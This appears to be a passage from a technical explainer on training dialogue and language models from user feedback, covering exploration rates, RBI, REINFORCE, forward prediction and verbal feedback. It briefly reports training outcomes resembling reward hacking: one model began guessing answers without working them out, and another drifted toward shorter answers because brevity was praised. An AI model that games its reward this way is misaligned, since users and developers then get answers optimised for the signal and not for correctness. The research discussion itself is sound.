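The loss in served accuracy is ε(a − 1/K), so it grows as the model improves and is smallest when the model most needs new labels. The model that always answers "kitchen" loses no accuracy by exploring, because a random place is right just as often. At an ε of 0.5, a model with a test accuracy of 50 percent loses 17 percentage points and a perfect one loses 42.

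The people who ask questions during training receive the random answers, while much of the benefit goes to those who ask later. In the simulator, no real person receives them. The paid workers who later reacted to the model's answers could see the right answers, so a wrong one could not mislead them. Someone who asks a chatbot a real question usually doesn't know the answer and may believe a random one.

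Uniformly random answers can also be absurd, such as a genre in reply to a question about an actor. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) advises against ε-greedy choice because it treats all the answers the model does not prefer as equally plausible, and recommends choosing at random among plausible alternatives instead. In its example, developers want to estimate from old conversations how well a new model would do. The old model had 20 possible actions and an ε of 0.1, so it took each action it did not prefer only once in 200 times. If the new model agrees with the old one half the time and otherwise acts at random, 1,000 recorded conversations are only about as useful for the estimate as 10.

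Bietti and colleagues tested a version of this idea that explores only actions the best policy might plausibly take. It often improved on ordinary ε-greedy, though other exploration methods often did better. The restriction has to be based on something other than the model's own confidence, because a model that gives "kitchen" a 99 percent probability on every question would, in most cases, assign the right answer too little probability to count as plausible.

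### When varied questions are enough

Exploration has drawbacks, so it matters whether a learner could do without it. When Bietti and colleagues compared methods on classification datasets, a greedy learner came a close second. They point to theoretical work showing that enough variety in the inputs can replace deliberate exploration.

*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) states the result of that comparison more strongly, reporting that the greedy learner beat a wide range of algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets. It also proposes a compromise called Greedy-First, which starts without exploration and switches to it only if the data indicate that greedy learning is not converging. Plain greedy learning and Greedy-First did best on two datasets of patient records, and Greedy-First did best on a third. On a fourth, about doses of the blood thinner warfarin,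 greedy learning did best over the period tested, but according to the paper, the exploring algorithms should overtake it over a longer one.

The stories and film questions of 2016 were also varied, but RBI could still get stuck on them. Varied inputs help only if they change the model's greedy choice, and they no longer do once the model answers "kitchen" to every story. Unlike RBI, the greedy learner of Bietti and colleagues also learned from its mistakes. Its success is therefore good evidence that not every learner needs an ε of 0.2 or 0.5, but it only weakly suggests that RBI can do without random answers.

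### Lowering the rate over time

Exploration loses more reward as the model improves, so developers often reduce it during training. *Scalable and Interpretable Contextual Bandits* (2025) distinguishes an ε that decays over time from an adaptive ε, which depends on how well learning is going or on the gaps between the actions' estimated values.

A schedule can lower ε too fast. If ε reaches zero before the model has learned when to answer "playground", RBI cannot add that label later. The same happens if users start to ask about new films after exploration has ended. Schedules from bandit theory therefore lower ε slowly. Gappletron, the algorithm from *Beyond Bandit Feedback in Online Multiclass Classification*, has a minimum exploration rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of questions so far. With a constant of 1, this amounts to about 200 random draws in the first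 10,000 questions, and the total grows without limit.

Above that minimum, Gappletron explores more when the model is unsure. In one version with six labels, a model that gives its top label a probability of 60 percent answers at random 29 percent of the time. At 99 percent, this part of the rule would give a rate of only 0.6 percent. A model that has collapsed and is confident would then depend on the minimum rate for its random answers, at least early in training, when that minimum is higher.

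In *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-Being*, Tang (2026) developed a chatbot that interviews people at a university about campus life and used it to compare fixed and decaying exploration rates. After each reply, the chatbot chooses one of five kinds of follow-up, such as asking for a concrete example or acknowledging what the person said (which Tang calls validation). Its reward is the change in the quality of the next reply, scored for length, self-disclosure, emotion and specificity. It starts each conversation with value estimates from 96 earlier conversations, adjusts them over 15 exchanges, and then discards the adjustments.

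Tang ran 20 conversations for each rate, with the language model GPT-4o-mini playing four kinds of students. The baseline program did not learn and picked follow-ups at random, in the same proportions as an earlier chatbot. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the learning program and the baseline were equally good.

| Exploration rate | Mean gain in reply quality | p-value against baseline | Share of validation |
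|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.006 | – | 0.8% |
| 0.15 | +0.087 | 0.078 | 2.9% |
| 0.30 | +0.070 | 0.044 | 7.9% |
| 0.40 falling to 0.05 | +0.034 | 0.345 | 3.8% |

Tang's data don't support ranking the rates. Tang recommends the fixed rate of 0.30, because only its gain differed significantly from the baseline, and concludes that fixed rates suit short conversations better than decaying ones. The rate of 0.15 had the largest average gain, but its results varied more. Tang did not test the rates against each other, and the reported averages and spreads imply no significant difference between any two of them. The result for 0.30 would also no longer be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

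The advantage of 0.30 is clearer on a second measure, the quality of the last reply, which was 0.582 compared with 0.465 for the baseline (p = 0.005). But about a third of that difference was already there at the first exchange, before the program could have learned anything from the conversation.

At a rate of 0.15, reply quality fell during the last five exchanges. Tang attributes the drop to settling too early on a poor strategy, which suggests the rate might be too low. The drop was the only significant result among nine comparisons of rates and phases. If the nine tests were independent and exploration had no effect, at least one would come out significant about 37 percent of the time.

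Tang takes the rise in validation, shown in the last column of the table, as a sign that the program learned its value. But random draws alone would produce validation in 3 percent of exchanges at a rate of 0.15, in 6 percent at 0.30, and in about 4 percent under the decaying schedule. These figures are close to the observed ones, so most of the increase may come from the random draws. For the same reason, a collapsed dialogue model with a high ε can appear to use all its labels, so developers need to count its greedy choices separately to tell whether it has recovered.

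## Sampling answers and learning from failures: REINFORCE

Li and colleagues tested REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, as their second way of learning from rewards. The model draws every answer at random from its own probabilities instead of using an exploration rate, so a label with a probability of 8 percent comes up about once in 12 questions. REINFORCE also learns from answers that earn no reward, which RBI discards.

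### What one update does

After each answer, REINFORCE moves the network's parameters in the direction

∇ log p(a) · (r − b)

Here p(a) is the probability the model gave its answer a, and r is the reward. The gradient ∇ log p(a) is the direction that makes this answer more likely. The baseline b is a prediction of the reward. The update makes the answer more likely if the reward is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower.

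Li and colleagues calculated the baseline with a separate linear regression, which takes the memory network's final vector for the question and outputs one number. They trained the regression to minimize the squared difference between that number and the actual reward, without backpropagating this error into the memory network.

With rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of 0, REINFORCE's update is ∇ log p(a) for a rewarded answer and zero for an unrewarded one. RBI takes the same step, since it minimizes −log p(a) over the rewarded answers. REINFORCE therefore differs from RBI in how it chooses answers and in its baseline, which makes unrewarded answers less likely.

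When a model prefers "kitchen" whatever the story, sampling alone can keep rewards from strengthening that preference. Each reward raises the score of the given answer a in proportion to 1 − p(a), where p(a) is that answer's probability, and lowers the score of every other label in proportion to that label's own probability. Suppose the model gives "kitchen" a probability of 60 percent and each of the other five places 8 percent. In 600 questions, it answers "kitchen" 360 times and is right 60 times. It names another place 240 times and is right 40 times. The 60 rewards for "kitchen" raise its score by 0.4 each, and the 40 other rewards lower it by 0.6 each. The increases and decreases both total 24, so on average the general preference for "kitchen" stays the same. Under greedy choice, all 100 rewards would go to "kitchen" and raise its score.

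This balance becomes fragile as the model grows more confident. When "kitchen" has a probability of 99 percent, the model names another place only 6 times in 600 and is right about once. That one correct answer has to offset 99 small pushes in favour of "kitchen", and without it "kitchen" becomes even more likely.

With a baseline of 1/6, learning still depends on luck, but the model also learns from its wrong answers. The 99 right answers of "kitchen" now count 5/6 each and the 495 wrong ones count −1/6 each, so their effects on the general preference for "kitchen" cancel out. They still raise "kitchen" for the stories where it is right and lower it for the others, which is what the model needs to learn. The six answers that name another place also cancel out if exactly one of them is right. If all six are wrong, each raises "kitchen", and the total gain is as large as without a baseline.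 A baseline is meant to make the updates less erratic. It leaves the average update unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the chosen answer, because the probabilities always add up to one.

The model would learn little from its failures here if the baseline were very accurate. If the regression could separate out the stories the model gets wrong, it would predict a reward of almost 0 for them. After a failure, r − b would then be close to 0, and the update would almost vanish. A baseline of 1/6 lets the model learn from these failures because it is the same for every story.

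In Task 6, the teacher withholds the reward for half of the right answers, which adds noise to REINFORCE's updates. For a model that is right nine times in ten, the average reward is 0.45. After subtracting this average, a right answer counts 0.55 when the teacher rewards it and −0.45 when the teacher doesn't, while a wrong answer always counts −0.45. Right answers still gain on average, but half of the updates on them make them less likely. RBI avoids this noise by ignoring answers that earn no reward, which may be one reason why learning from failures brought no visible advantage in 2016.

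### Exploring by probability

ε-greedy choice guarantees every label a minimum number of trials. With six labels and an ε of 0.1, the model gives each label at least once in 60 questions on average, however confident it is. Sampling has no such minimum. The model tries a right answer with a probability of 0.02 about once in 50 questions, but at a probability of 0.0001 it takes about 10,000.

A sampling model therefore explores more than an ε-greedy one when its scores are close together, and less when one answer is far ahead. If "kitchen" scores 2 points above the other five places, the sampling model gives each of them about once in 12 questions. With a lead of 4 points, it gives each about once in 60, the same as an ε-greedy model. With a lead of 9 points, it gives each about once in 8,100.

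How often users get wrong answers follows the same pattern. Suppose "kitchen" is the right answer and the model gives it a probability of 60 percent. Greedy choice is always right, ε-greedy choice is right 92 percent of the time, and sampling is right only 60 percent of the time. At a probability of 99 percent, sampling is right more often than ε-greedy choice, and it needs no schedule for lowering the exploration rate. Once the model has learned to answer "who" questions with names, sampling also produces fewer absurd answers than uniform draws do.

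However, sampling works well only when the model's confidence is justified. A collapsed model explores least because it is confident in the same answer to every question.

REINFORCE still learned in Li and colleagues' experiments. On both the stories and the films, it did as well as RBI did at RBI's best exploration rate, and it didn't require a search for the right ε.

### How fast a learner commits itself

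A learner that samples can still get stuck if it becomes certain too quickly. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the committal rate to measure how quickly this happens. If a learner happens to choose the same option every time, and the combined probability of all other options shrinks like 1/t^α after t choices, its committal rate is α.

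They prove that a learner can be certain of finding the best option only if its committal rate for every worse option is at most 1. To see why, suppose the chance of trying something else at step t is 1/t, starting from the second step. The chance of never trying anything else in n steps is then 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows. If the chance at each step is 1/t² instead, the chance of never trying anything else levels off at 1/2, so half of all such learners would repeat the same choice forever.

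REINFORCE has a committal rate of exactly 1, because its updates are proportional to 1 − p(a) and shrink as the model becomes more certain. Mei and colleagues compare it with two methods that learn faster when they know the reward of every option. One of them, natural policy gradient, does not shrink its updates this way, so ten rewards in a row that each raise an option's score by 1 cut the odds of every alternative by a factor of about 22,000. Both methods have an infinite committal rate, and when they learn from sampled options, they settle on a worse option with positive probability.

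The paper also proves a trade-off between speed and certainty for learners that do not become less likely to choose the best option when they choose it. If such a learner commits to some worse option as fast as to the best one, it cannot both be sure of finding the best option and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t.

RBI fails because its greedy choice never tries the alternatives, even while the model gives "kitchen" a probability of only 60 percent. Its updates are not too aggressive, since it takes the same shrinking steps as REINFORCE.

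A learner needs a low committal rate, but that doesn't guarantee success, since a learner that never changes also has one. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved that REINFORCE without a baseline finds the best option with probability 1 if its learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is small enough. No option's probability falls faster than about 1/t after t steps, so the learner keeps returning to every option. But the permitted learning rate depends on the differences between the options' rewards, which aren't available to the learner.

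Mei and several of the same co-authors removed this condition in *Small steps no more* (2025), which proves that any constant learning rate works. The key step is a proof by contradiction. If the learner eventually chose only one option, the others would come up only finitely often, which is possible only if the sum of their probabilities over all future steps is finite. The favoured option's score rises in proportion to those probabilities, so it could rise only by a finite amount. But with finite scores, every option keeps a probability above some fixed minimum, so the learner would choose all of them infinitely often, which is a contradiction. The learner must therefore choose at least two options infinitely often. The rest of the proof shows that the best option is always among them and that its probability goes to 1.

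### What the proofs leave out

A learner can try an option infinitely often and still try it very rarely. If the option's probability at question t were 1/t, the learner would try it about 10 times in the first 10,000 questions and about 14 times in the first million. With six labels and an ε of 0.1, it would try the option at least 167 times in the first 10,000 questions and 16,667 times in the first million.

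The proof for arbitrary learning rates gives no limit on how long the learner takes to get near the best option. *Small steps no more* reports a simulation with four options, run ten times for a million steps at each of four learning rates. All the runs at rates of 1 and 10 converged quickly. At a rate of 100, one of the ten runs stayed far from the best reward for at least most of the million steps, and at 1,000, three did. With a high learning rate, a few early rewards can make the learner nearly certain of a worse option. Its updates then become tiny in both directions, which protects it from committing too early but also slows its recovery.

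The proofs of 2023 and 2025 assume that no two options have the same average reward. A question with one right answer breaks this assumption, because all the wrong answers earn 0. The papers present ties as an open problem, with the result expected to hold. For a single question with its own scores and no baseline, a simpler argument is enough. Only the right answer earns a reward, so only that answer is reinforced. Its probability never falls, and the model keeps finding it until that probability is close to 1. The argument also holds in Task 6, where the right answer earns a reward half the time.

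A more serious gap is that these proofs assume that every option has a separate score, whereas a neural network computes all its scores from shared parameters. Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, study the simplest form of sharing, in which each option has a fixed list of features and its score is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for all options. In one example, three options have rewards of 12, 8 and 4 and features (8, 0), (2, 5) and (2, 1). From some starting points, the learner never converges to the option with a reward of 12, even if it knows all the rewards exactly.

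This can happen because of how the features are related. When the learner shifts its preference from the third option to the second, the weights move in the direction (0, 4), the difference between their features. This lowers the first option's score relative to the third. Learning that the option with value 8 is better than the one with value 4 can therefore lead the learner away from the one with value 12. Lin and colleagues prove that the learner converges on the best option from any starting point if some set of weights ranks the options correctly and the features meet further conditions that exclude such conflicts. Their proof assumes no ties and covers a single repeated decision, not many different questions.

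Sharing parameters across many questions can make REINFORCE very slow, even if it eventually succeeds. Schaul and colleagues, whose learner stalled under such sharing, compare REINFORCE's steps with those of supervised learning. If the model gives the right answer with probability u, the size of a supervised step is proportional to 1 − u. The average REINFORCE step is proportional to u(1 − u), because the model has to give the right answer before it can learn from it. When u is 1 percent, REINFORCE learns 100 times more slowly than supervised learning.

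In Schaul and colleagues' example with two questions, overall accuracy improves about 640 times more slowly when the model is right 99 percent of the time on one question and 1 percent on the other than when it is right half the time on both. When accuracy starts low on both questions, they calculate a chance of over 50 percent that it initially rises on the question the model answers better and falls on the other. Their equations describe average updates, so a baseline would not remove these stalls.

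So no proof fully explains why REINFORCE worked on the memory network. The theory explains why separate scores are safe and why sharing might cause long delays. In the 2016 experiments on those stories and film questions, REINFORCE performed no worse than a well-tuned RBI despite any such delays.

### Do language models need their failures?

Li and colleagues' comparison changed two things, since REINFORCE both sampled its answers and learned from failures. Recent work on large language models helps separate their effects. In a common form of training, a model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program checks the final answers. The methods below all sample their answers but differ in what they do with wrong ones.

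*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested RAFT, which is essentially RBI with sampled answers. The model writes four solutions to each problem and trains on the correct ones. A variant, RAFT++, also corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the solutions and limits how far one update can go. The paper compared both with GRPO, a relative of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the four solutions as its baseline. GRPO subtracts this baseline from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the four rewards.

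Ignoring failures lowered scores very little. On three mathematics benchmarks, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 23.6 percent before training, 56.1 after RAFT++, which ignores failures, and 56.3 after GRPO, which uses them. A LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters rose from 13.1 to 27.6 with RAFT++ and 28.4 with GRPO. A plain version of REINFORCE, with rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline, used the failures but scored lower than RAFT++, at 53.9 for Qwen and 24.2 for LLaMA.

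RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds and fell behind. Its entropy had dropped much more quickly, and Xiong and colleagues think the model was no longer producing enough different solutions to learn from. An additional experiment on the LLaMA model supports this: when they allowed unlikely words to gain more probability in a single update, entropy stayed more stable and RAFT++ did better late in training.

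*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) traced the drop in entropy to the successes. A success makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's answer more likely and all others less likely. Since the model mostly chooses tokens that were already likely, successes tend to concentrate its probabilities, while failures tend to spread them out.

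They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one kind of example at a time. The table shows averages over five sets of math problems, with 64 attempts per problem.

| Training | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 68.4% | – |
| Successes only | 42.3% | 67.7% | 0.015 |
| Failures only | 42.7% | 73.5% | 0.884 |
| Both (GRPO) | 45.0% | 71.3% | 0.018 |

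Training on successes doubled the model's accuracy but did not increase the share of problems it could solve in 64 attempts. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, much as RBI perfects the labels it already uses. Training on failures alone reached about the same accuracy and let the model solve a wider range of problems.

Adding failures did not preserve entropy, however. GRPO used both successes and failures and ended with almost as little entropy as training on successes alone. Its accuracy was still higher, so low entropy does not reliably indicate poor performance. Jin and colleagues found that the relationship between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task. For label collapse, the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts is more informative than entropy, because it shows whether the model has become unlikely to produce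 right answers.

These models also started from a much better position than the memory network of 2016. They had already learned from large amounts of text and could solve two thirds of the problems in 64 attempts. An untrained network with close to 0 percent accuracy has few successes to imitate, so the good results of RAFT++ do not show that a network can learn from scratch using only its successes.

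### When failures do harm

How much failures help depends on the model. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One model improved when trained on only successes or only failures, but improved more when trained on both. Another, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, got worse when trained on either kind alone. The third, when trained only on successes, began guessing answers without working them out, and its reward fell sharply before recovering. When trained only on failures, it made no steady progress and eventually wrote garbled text.

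Penalizing wrong answers can lead to such garbled text when a model writes freely instead of choosing from a list. Penalizing a model with six labels for answering "playground" moves probability to the other five labels, one of which is right. In a language model, the probability taken from a wrong solution goes to other tokens, and most sequences of tokens are nonsense. Lowering the probability of enough likely tokens can therefore make nonsense more likely without making the right solution easier to find.

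Problems that the model never solves are a particular risk. In Xiong and colleagues' tests of plain REINFORCE, removing problems with four wrong solutions improved the reward most, while removing those with four correct solutions helped little. With both groups removed, the Qwen model reached 56.4 percent, about the same as GRPO. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores problems with only wrong solutions. In GRPO, if all four solutions are wrong, each reward equals the group's average, so the difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

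They also ran REINFORCE with the group average as its baseline but without dividing by the standard deviation. By the same arithmetic, this version also ignores problems with four wrong solutions, but its reward did not improve and its training became less stable. So ignoring those problems is probably not the whole explanation.

Another option is to keep the failures and change how much they count. Tang and colleagues got the best results on one Qwen model when successes counted half as much as failures. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended medical questions, which are closer to ordinary dialogue because they have no single right answer. They treated a response as a success if its reward was at least its group's average. On one of their two datasets, they got the best results when failures counted five times as much as successes.

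That ratio depends on how one measures quality. Zeng and colleagues chose it by how closely responses matched a reference answer in wording and meaning. On their other dataset, training on failures alone scored highest on both measures, with 0.194 for wording and 0.792 for meaning, compared with 0.147 and 0.688 for successes alone. But when a language model judged the quality of the reasoning, successes alone scored 0.783 and failures alone 0.544. Counting failures five times as much also made the reward fluctuate strongly late in training, although the reward reached the highest level of any setting.

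## Learning from the user's words: forward prediction

RBI and REINFORCE both reduce a user's reaction to a number. Suppose the teacher asks who acted in *Licence to Kill*, the model answers "Billy Madison", and the teacher replies, "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton." RBI discards the dialogue, and REINFORCE makes "Billy Madison" less likely. The third method that Li and colleagues tested, forward prediction (FP), learns from the words of the teacher's reply. It ignores rewards and trains the model to predict how the teacher will reply to the model's answer. Weston had introduced FP for his fixed records.

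### How predicting a reply teaches an answer

The network that predicts replies contains the network that chooses answers. For each stored dialogue, it goes through these steps:

1. It computes the vector u from the question and the facts, and from u a probability pᵢ for each label, just as when it chooses an answer.
2. It averages the label vectors yᵢ, weighting each by its probability. If the network is confident, the average is close to the vector of its preferred label.
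3. It marks the answer a that the model gave in the dialogue. To do so, it adds a learned vector β, multiplied by that answer's probability pₐ.
4. It adds u and compares the total with a vector for each possible reply. A second softmax gives each reply a probability.
5. A training step makes the teacher's actual reply more likely.

Steps 2 and 3 produce the vector

o = Σᵢ pᵢyᵢ + pₐβ

and the probability of a reply r is proportional to exp((u + o)·xᵣ), where xᵣ is the vector of that reply.

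In the film example, the network has to rate "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton" above the same sentence with another name. Weston's model builds the vectors of answers and replies from the same word vectors, so it can predict this reply better when "Timothy Dalton" contributes a lot to o, which happens when that label has a high probability. The training step therefore raises this probability, even though the model gave a different answer and earned no reward.

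After training, the developers remove the layers that predict replies. This leaves the ordinary memory network, whose policy is to give the label with the highest pᵢ.

The marker β also allows the network to learn from a plain "yes" or "no". Suppose the network gives "kitchen" a probability of 90 percent and the other five places 2 percent each. If the model answered "kitchen", o contains 0.9β, but if it answered "playground", o contains only 0.02β. The network can learn to predict praise when o contains a lot of β and "no" when it contains very little. This works only if the network gives the right answer a high probability because, as Weston explains, it cannot predict whether the teacher will approve without identifying the right answer.

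Nothing in this procedure marks "yes" as better than "no". The network could also spread its probability over the five wrong places and give the right one zero. A right answer would then add nothing and a wrong one 0.2β, which separates praise from "no" less clearly than adding β for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. This weaker separation may be why training tends to favour the right answer. With only two possible answers, both arrangements would separate the replies equally well, so the network could learn to favour the wrong answer.

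FP works without any rewards. In Weston's Task 7, where the teacher never gives one, FP answered 98 to 100 percent of the story questions correctly, depending on the record, while RBI answered 20 to 29 percent. On the film questions, FP scored 53 to 60 percent and RBI about 21.

How much FP learns from a wrong answer depends on whether the reply contains the right one. When trained on the record in which only 1 percent of the answers were right, FP scored 99 percent on the stories if the teacher supplied the right answer (Task 3), but 30 percent if the teacher only said yes or no (Task 2). RBI scored 91 percent on Task 2 with the same share of right answers. Li and colleagues found a similar gap using scripted reactions to 10,000 answers about films. FP alone reached 36.1 percent accuracy when the replies contained the right answers and 18.8 percent when they did not.

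If users correct the model, FP can learn an answer that the model has never given. RBI needs random answers to find such an answer. If users only say yes or no, FP, like RBI, depends on the model finding the right answer.

FP learns nothing useful when there is no reply to predict, as in Task 1, and it has trouble when the correction comes later in the conversation. In Task 9, the learner is told it is wrong, asks for help, and only then gets the right answer. FP's accuracy on the stories in this task was between 15 and 23 percent.

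### When every reply is praise

FP can fail because the model has become too accurate. A model that answers all 1,000 training questions correctly receives 1,000 replies of praise, which the simulator words in six ways. The network can predict these replies as well as possible by giving each wording a probability of one sixth, whatever the question and answer, so it no longer needs to track where Mary is. Training can still change the word vectors that the whole network shares, and if a change makes the model choose worse answers, no example in the batch corrects it.

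Li and colleagues observed this when they used batches as large as the dataset. In each round, a fixed model answered all the training questions, and they trained it on the replies until it stopped improving. The new model then answered the same questions in the next round. FP's accuracy on the stories of Task 6 was almost perfect for three rounds, fell to 30 percent in the fourth, returned to 100 percent in the fifth and fell to 29 percent in the sixth. Li and colleagues explain that the model no longer received enough negative replies after the third round. Once it got worse, it received corrections for its mistakes and recovered.

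The table compares this with Task 3. The number of corrections is estimated from the previous round's test accuracy or, in the first round, from the near-zero accuracy of an untrained network.

| Round | Task 6: corrections per 1,000 answers | Task 6: accuracy after training | Task 3: corrections per 1,000 answers | Task 3: accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 1,000 | 99% | almost 1,000 | 100% |
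| 2 | 10 | 96% | 0 | 19% |
| 3 | 40 | 100% | 810 | 86% |
| 4 | 0 | 30% | 140 | 30% |
| 5 | 700 | 100% | 700 | 99% |
| 6 | 0 | 29% | 10 | 22% |

In both tasks, the model was good after every batch with hundreds of corrections and bad after every batch with none. The results in between are less regular. About 10 corrections were enough in round 2 of Task 6 but not in round 6 of Task 3, and accuracy also collapsed after a batch with an estimated 140. That last estimate may be too high, because a model usually does better on the questions it trained on than on the test questions.

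Tasks 3 and 6 differ only in how often the teacher gives rewards. FP ignores rewards, so for FP they are the same task, and the differences between the two halves of the table presumably come from chance, such as different random starting weights. In the second round, for example, FP reached 96 percent in one run and 19 percent in the other. The alternation appears in both runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its timing varies.

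RBI stays stuck on a few labels, whereas FP learns to answer nearly everything before losing that ability, and its mistakes then restore the missing feedback. FP's lowest scores are also somewhat above the 17 percent a model would get by always naming the same place, if all six places are equally common, so a failed FP model may still use several labels. Li and colleagues write that it "always predicts the same responses", which could refer to its answers or to the replies it predicts.

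With large batches, a public chatbot would not recover until the next update, and everyone who asked it a question before then would talk to the bad model.

### Random answers and data balancing

Random answers help FP by producing mistakes, and therefore corrections. With six labels, even a perfect model gets a negative reply to 21 percent of its answers when ε is 0.25 and to 42 percent when ε is 0.5.

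Data balancing changes the training set but not the answers. The developers group the teacher's replies by kind and draw training examples equally from each group. If a batch contains 990 replies of praise and 10 corrections, each correction then counts 99 times as much as a reply of praise, and a network that always predicts praise is wrong on half of the training examples.

Li and colleagues kept all earlier dialogues and sampled from the whole history, because balancing a single batch would not help if it contained no corrections. They first picked one of the teacher's replies at random and then a story that had received it. The untrained network had made plenty of mistakes in the first round, so the history always contained corrections. These remain valid because the teacher would still react the same way to the same wrong answer.

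The table gives the accuracy after each of the six rounds, in percent.

| Method | Task 6 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|
| FP alone | 99, 96, 100, 30, 100, 29 | 100, 19, 86, 30, 99, 22 |
| FP with ε = 0.25 | 96, 88, 94, 26, 64, 99 | 99, 91, 93, 88, 94, 94 |
| FP with ε = 0.5 | 98, 98, 99, 98, 95, 99 | 98, 93, 97, 96, 95, 97 |
| FP with balancing | 99, 97, 97, 97, 97, 97 | 99, 97, 98, 98, 96, 97 |
| RBI and FP together | 99, 96, 97, 95, 94, 97 | 99, 99, 99, 99, 99, 99 |

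An ε of 0.5 prevented the collapse in both runs, but an ε of 0.25 prevented it in only one. A lack of negative replies does not easily explain the failure at 0.25. The model's accuracy was 94 percent before it fell to 26, so, counting its random answers, the model should have received about 250 corrections per 1,000 questions. Without exploration, the model in round 2 of Task 6 did not collapse with only about 10 per 1,000. The next batch at an ε of 0.25 should have contained about 760 corrections per 1,000 questions, yet accuracy recovered only to 64 percent. The share of negative replies clearly matters, but something else must have contributed, and two runs are too few to find a threshold between 0.25 and 0.5.

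Balancing has the best record among the methods that use only words. Its accuracy never fell below 96 percent, and it did not require the model to give deliberately wrong answers. Forward prediction also did better with either remedy than without one when batches were small.

But balancing can only reuse corrections that the developers already have. If users start asking about new films and nobody corrects the model's wrong answers, the history does not help. Grouping the replies is easy in a simulator, where they come from a short list of templates, but Li and colleagues note that real replies would require a more sophisticated grouping, since people can praise or correct an answer in many ways.

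### Why rewards steady forward prediction

Li and colleagues also trained one network with both RBI and FP. Weston had designed this combination so that the two methods share all weights except those in the layers that predict replies. For each answer, the network takes one training step toward predicting the reply and, if the answer earned a reward, one step toward repeating that answer.

FP and RBI need different kinds of data. An untrained model gets almost 1,000 corrections per 1,000 questions and very few rewards, so it learns mostly from FP. A perfect model gets no corrections, but it earns about 1,000 rewards in Task 3 and 500 in Task 6. Each reward gives RBI a correct answer to a specific question to learn from. A network that stopped distinguishing between the stories would do badly on these examples, so training on them keeps the model choosing answers according to the story when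 FP adds nothing.

Consistent with this account, the combination of RBI and FP needed neither random answers nor balancing. It stayed at 99 percent in Task 3 and between 94 and 99 percent in Task 6, where half of the rewards are missing. RBI alone was also stable with such large batches, but adding FP made the first round much better.

The combination was also the best method on Weston's fixed records of film questions. Averaged over all ten tasks, it scored 69 percent when half of the recorded answers were right, compared with 52 percent for either method alone. When only 1 percent were right, it scored 50 percent, compared with 40 percent for FP and 34 percent for RBI. However, Task 7 has no rewards for RBI to use, so the combination should be as exposed to the praise problem there as FP alone. Li and colleagues do not report an experiment with repeated rounds on that task.

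### A second round on film questions

In the experiment that started with a film model at 47.8 percent accuracy, the rate of random answers made almost no difference. Li and colleagues also varied the share of right answers that earned a reward, from none to all. Accuracy after the second round was between 49.3 and 50.4 percent for all 20 combinations of the two settings. With about 8,000 test questions, the standard error of each result is roughly 0.6 percentage points, so chance could account for most of that spread.

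A rough count of the corrections fits Li and colleagues' explanation that FP also learns from wrong answers. The script gave the right answer after about half of the model's mistakes and only marked the answer wrong after the rest. Without random answers, the model would have been right about 4,800 times in 10,000 and would have received the right answer about 2,600 times. If all its answers had been random, almost all would have been wrong, and it would have received the right answer nearly 5,000 times. Exploration therefore replaced praise for answers the model already knew with corrections for others, and the model apparently learned about as much from either.

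This experiment could not show whether exploration prevents the praise problem, because the model was wrong more than half the time and so got plenty of negative replies without exploration. The experiment also ran for only one further round, whereas FP on the stories of Task 6 failed in the fourth round.

The reactions were slightly less useful than the same number of right answers. With supervised learning, the same kind of network scored 47.6 percent after 10,000 human-written questions and 52.6 percent after 20,000. The model that learned from reactions scored about 50 percent after 1,000 questions with right answers and 20,000 scripted reactions.

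### Verbal feedback for large language models

A large language model can read a comment on its answer without special layers, and researchers have returned to learning from such comments. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) reverse the direction of FP. They train a model to produce an answer from a question and the comment that the answer received. When they use the model, they put a positive comment before the question, and the model writes the kind of answer that would receive that comment.

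They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem. They dropped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, and kept one right and one wrong solution for each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then commented on both. This selection resembles data balancing because it makes criticism as common as praise.

After this training, the model got 68.5 percent of one set of mathematics problems right when the question followed a positive comment and 17.1 percent when it followed a very negative one. In a second stage, the model wrote new solutions in response to positive comments, GPT-5-nano commented on these, and the model trained on the results. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 28.8 to 38.7 percent, about the same as the 38.4 percent that GRPO achieved with numerical rewards. The method uses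 GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to select which comments count as positive, but it does not train on the scores.

Luo and colleagues report a different instability in this second stage from the one in 2016. Some positive comments praised an answer for being concise. When the model aimed for such comments, it wrote shorter solutions, GPT-5-nano praised them for their brevity, and the next update shortened them further. The training loss also became erratic. After they removed comments about length, the solutions grew steadily longer. As in label collapse, the model's answers determined its next training data, which strengthened an existing tendency. But this instability came from the qualities that were praised, whereas FP failed because it received only praise. Their results show no alternation between good and bad rounds.

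The praise problem should also be less severe in this method, because the comment is an input and the model still has to predict the answer. If every comment were praise, the model would train on its own answers and learn little, but it would still have to use the question to meet the training objective.

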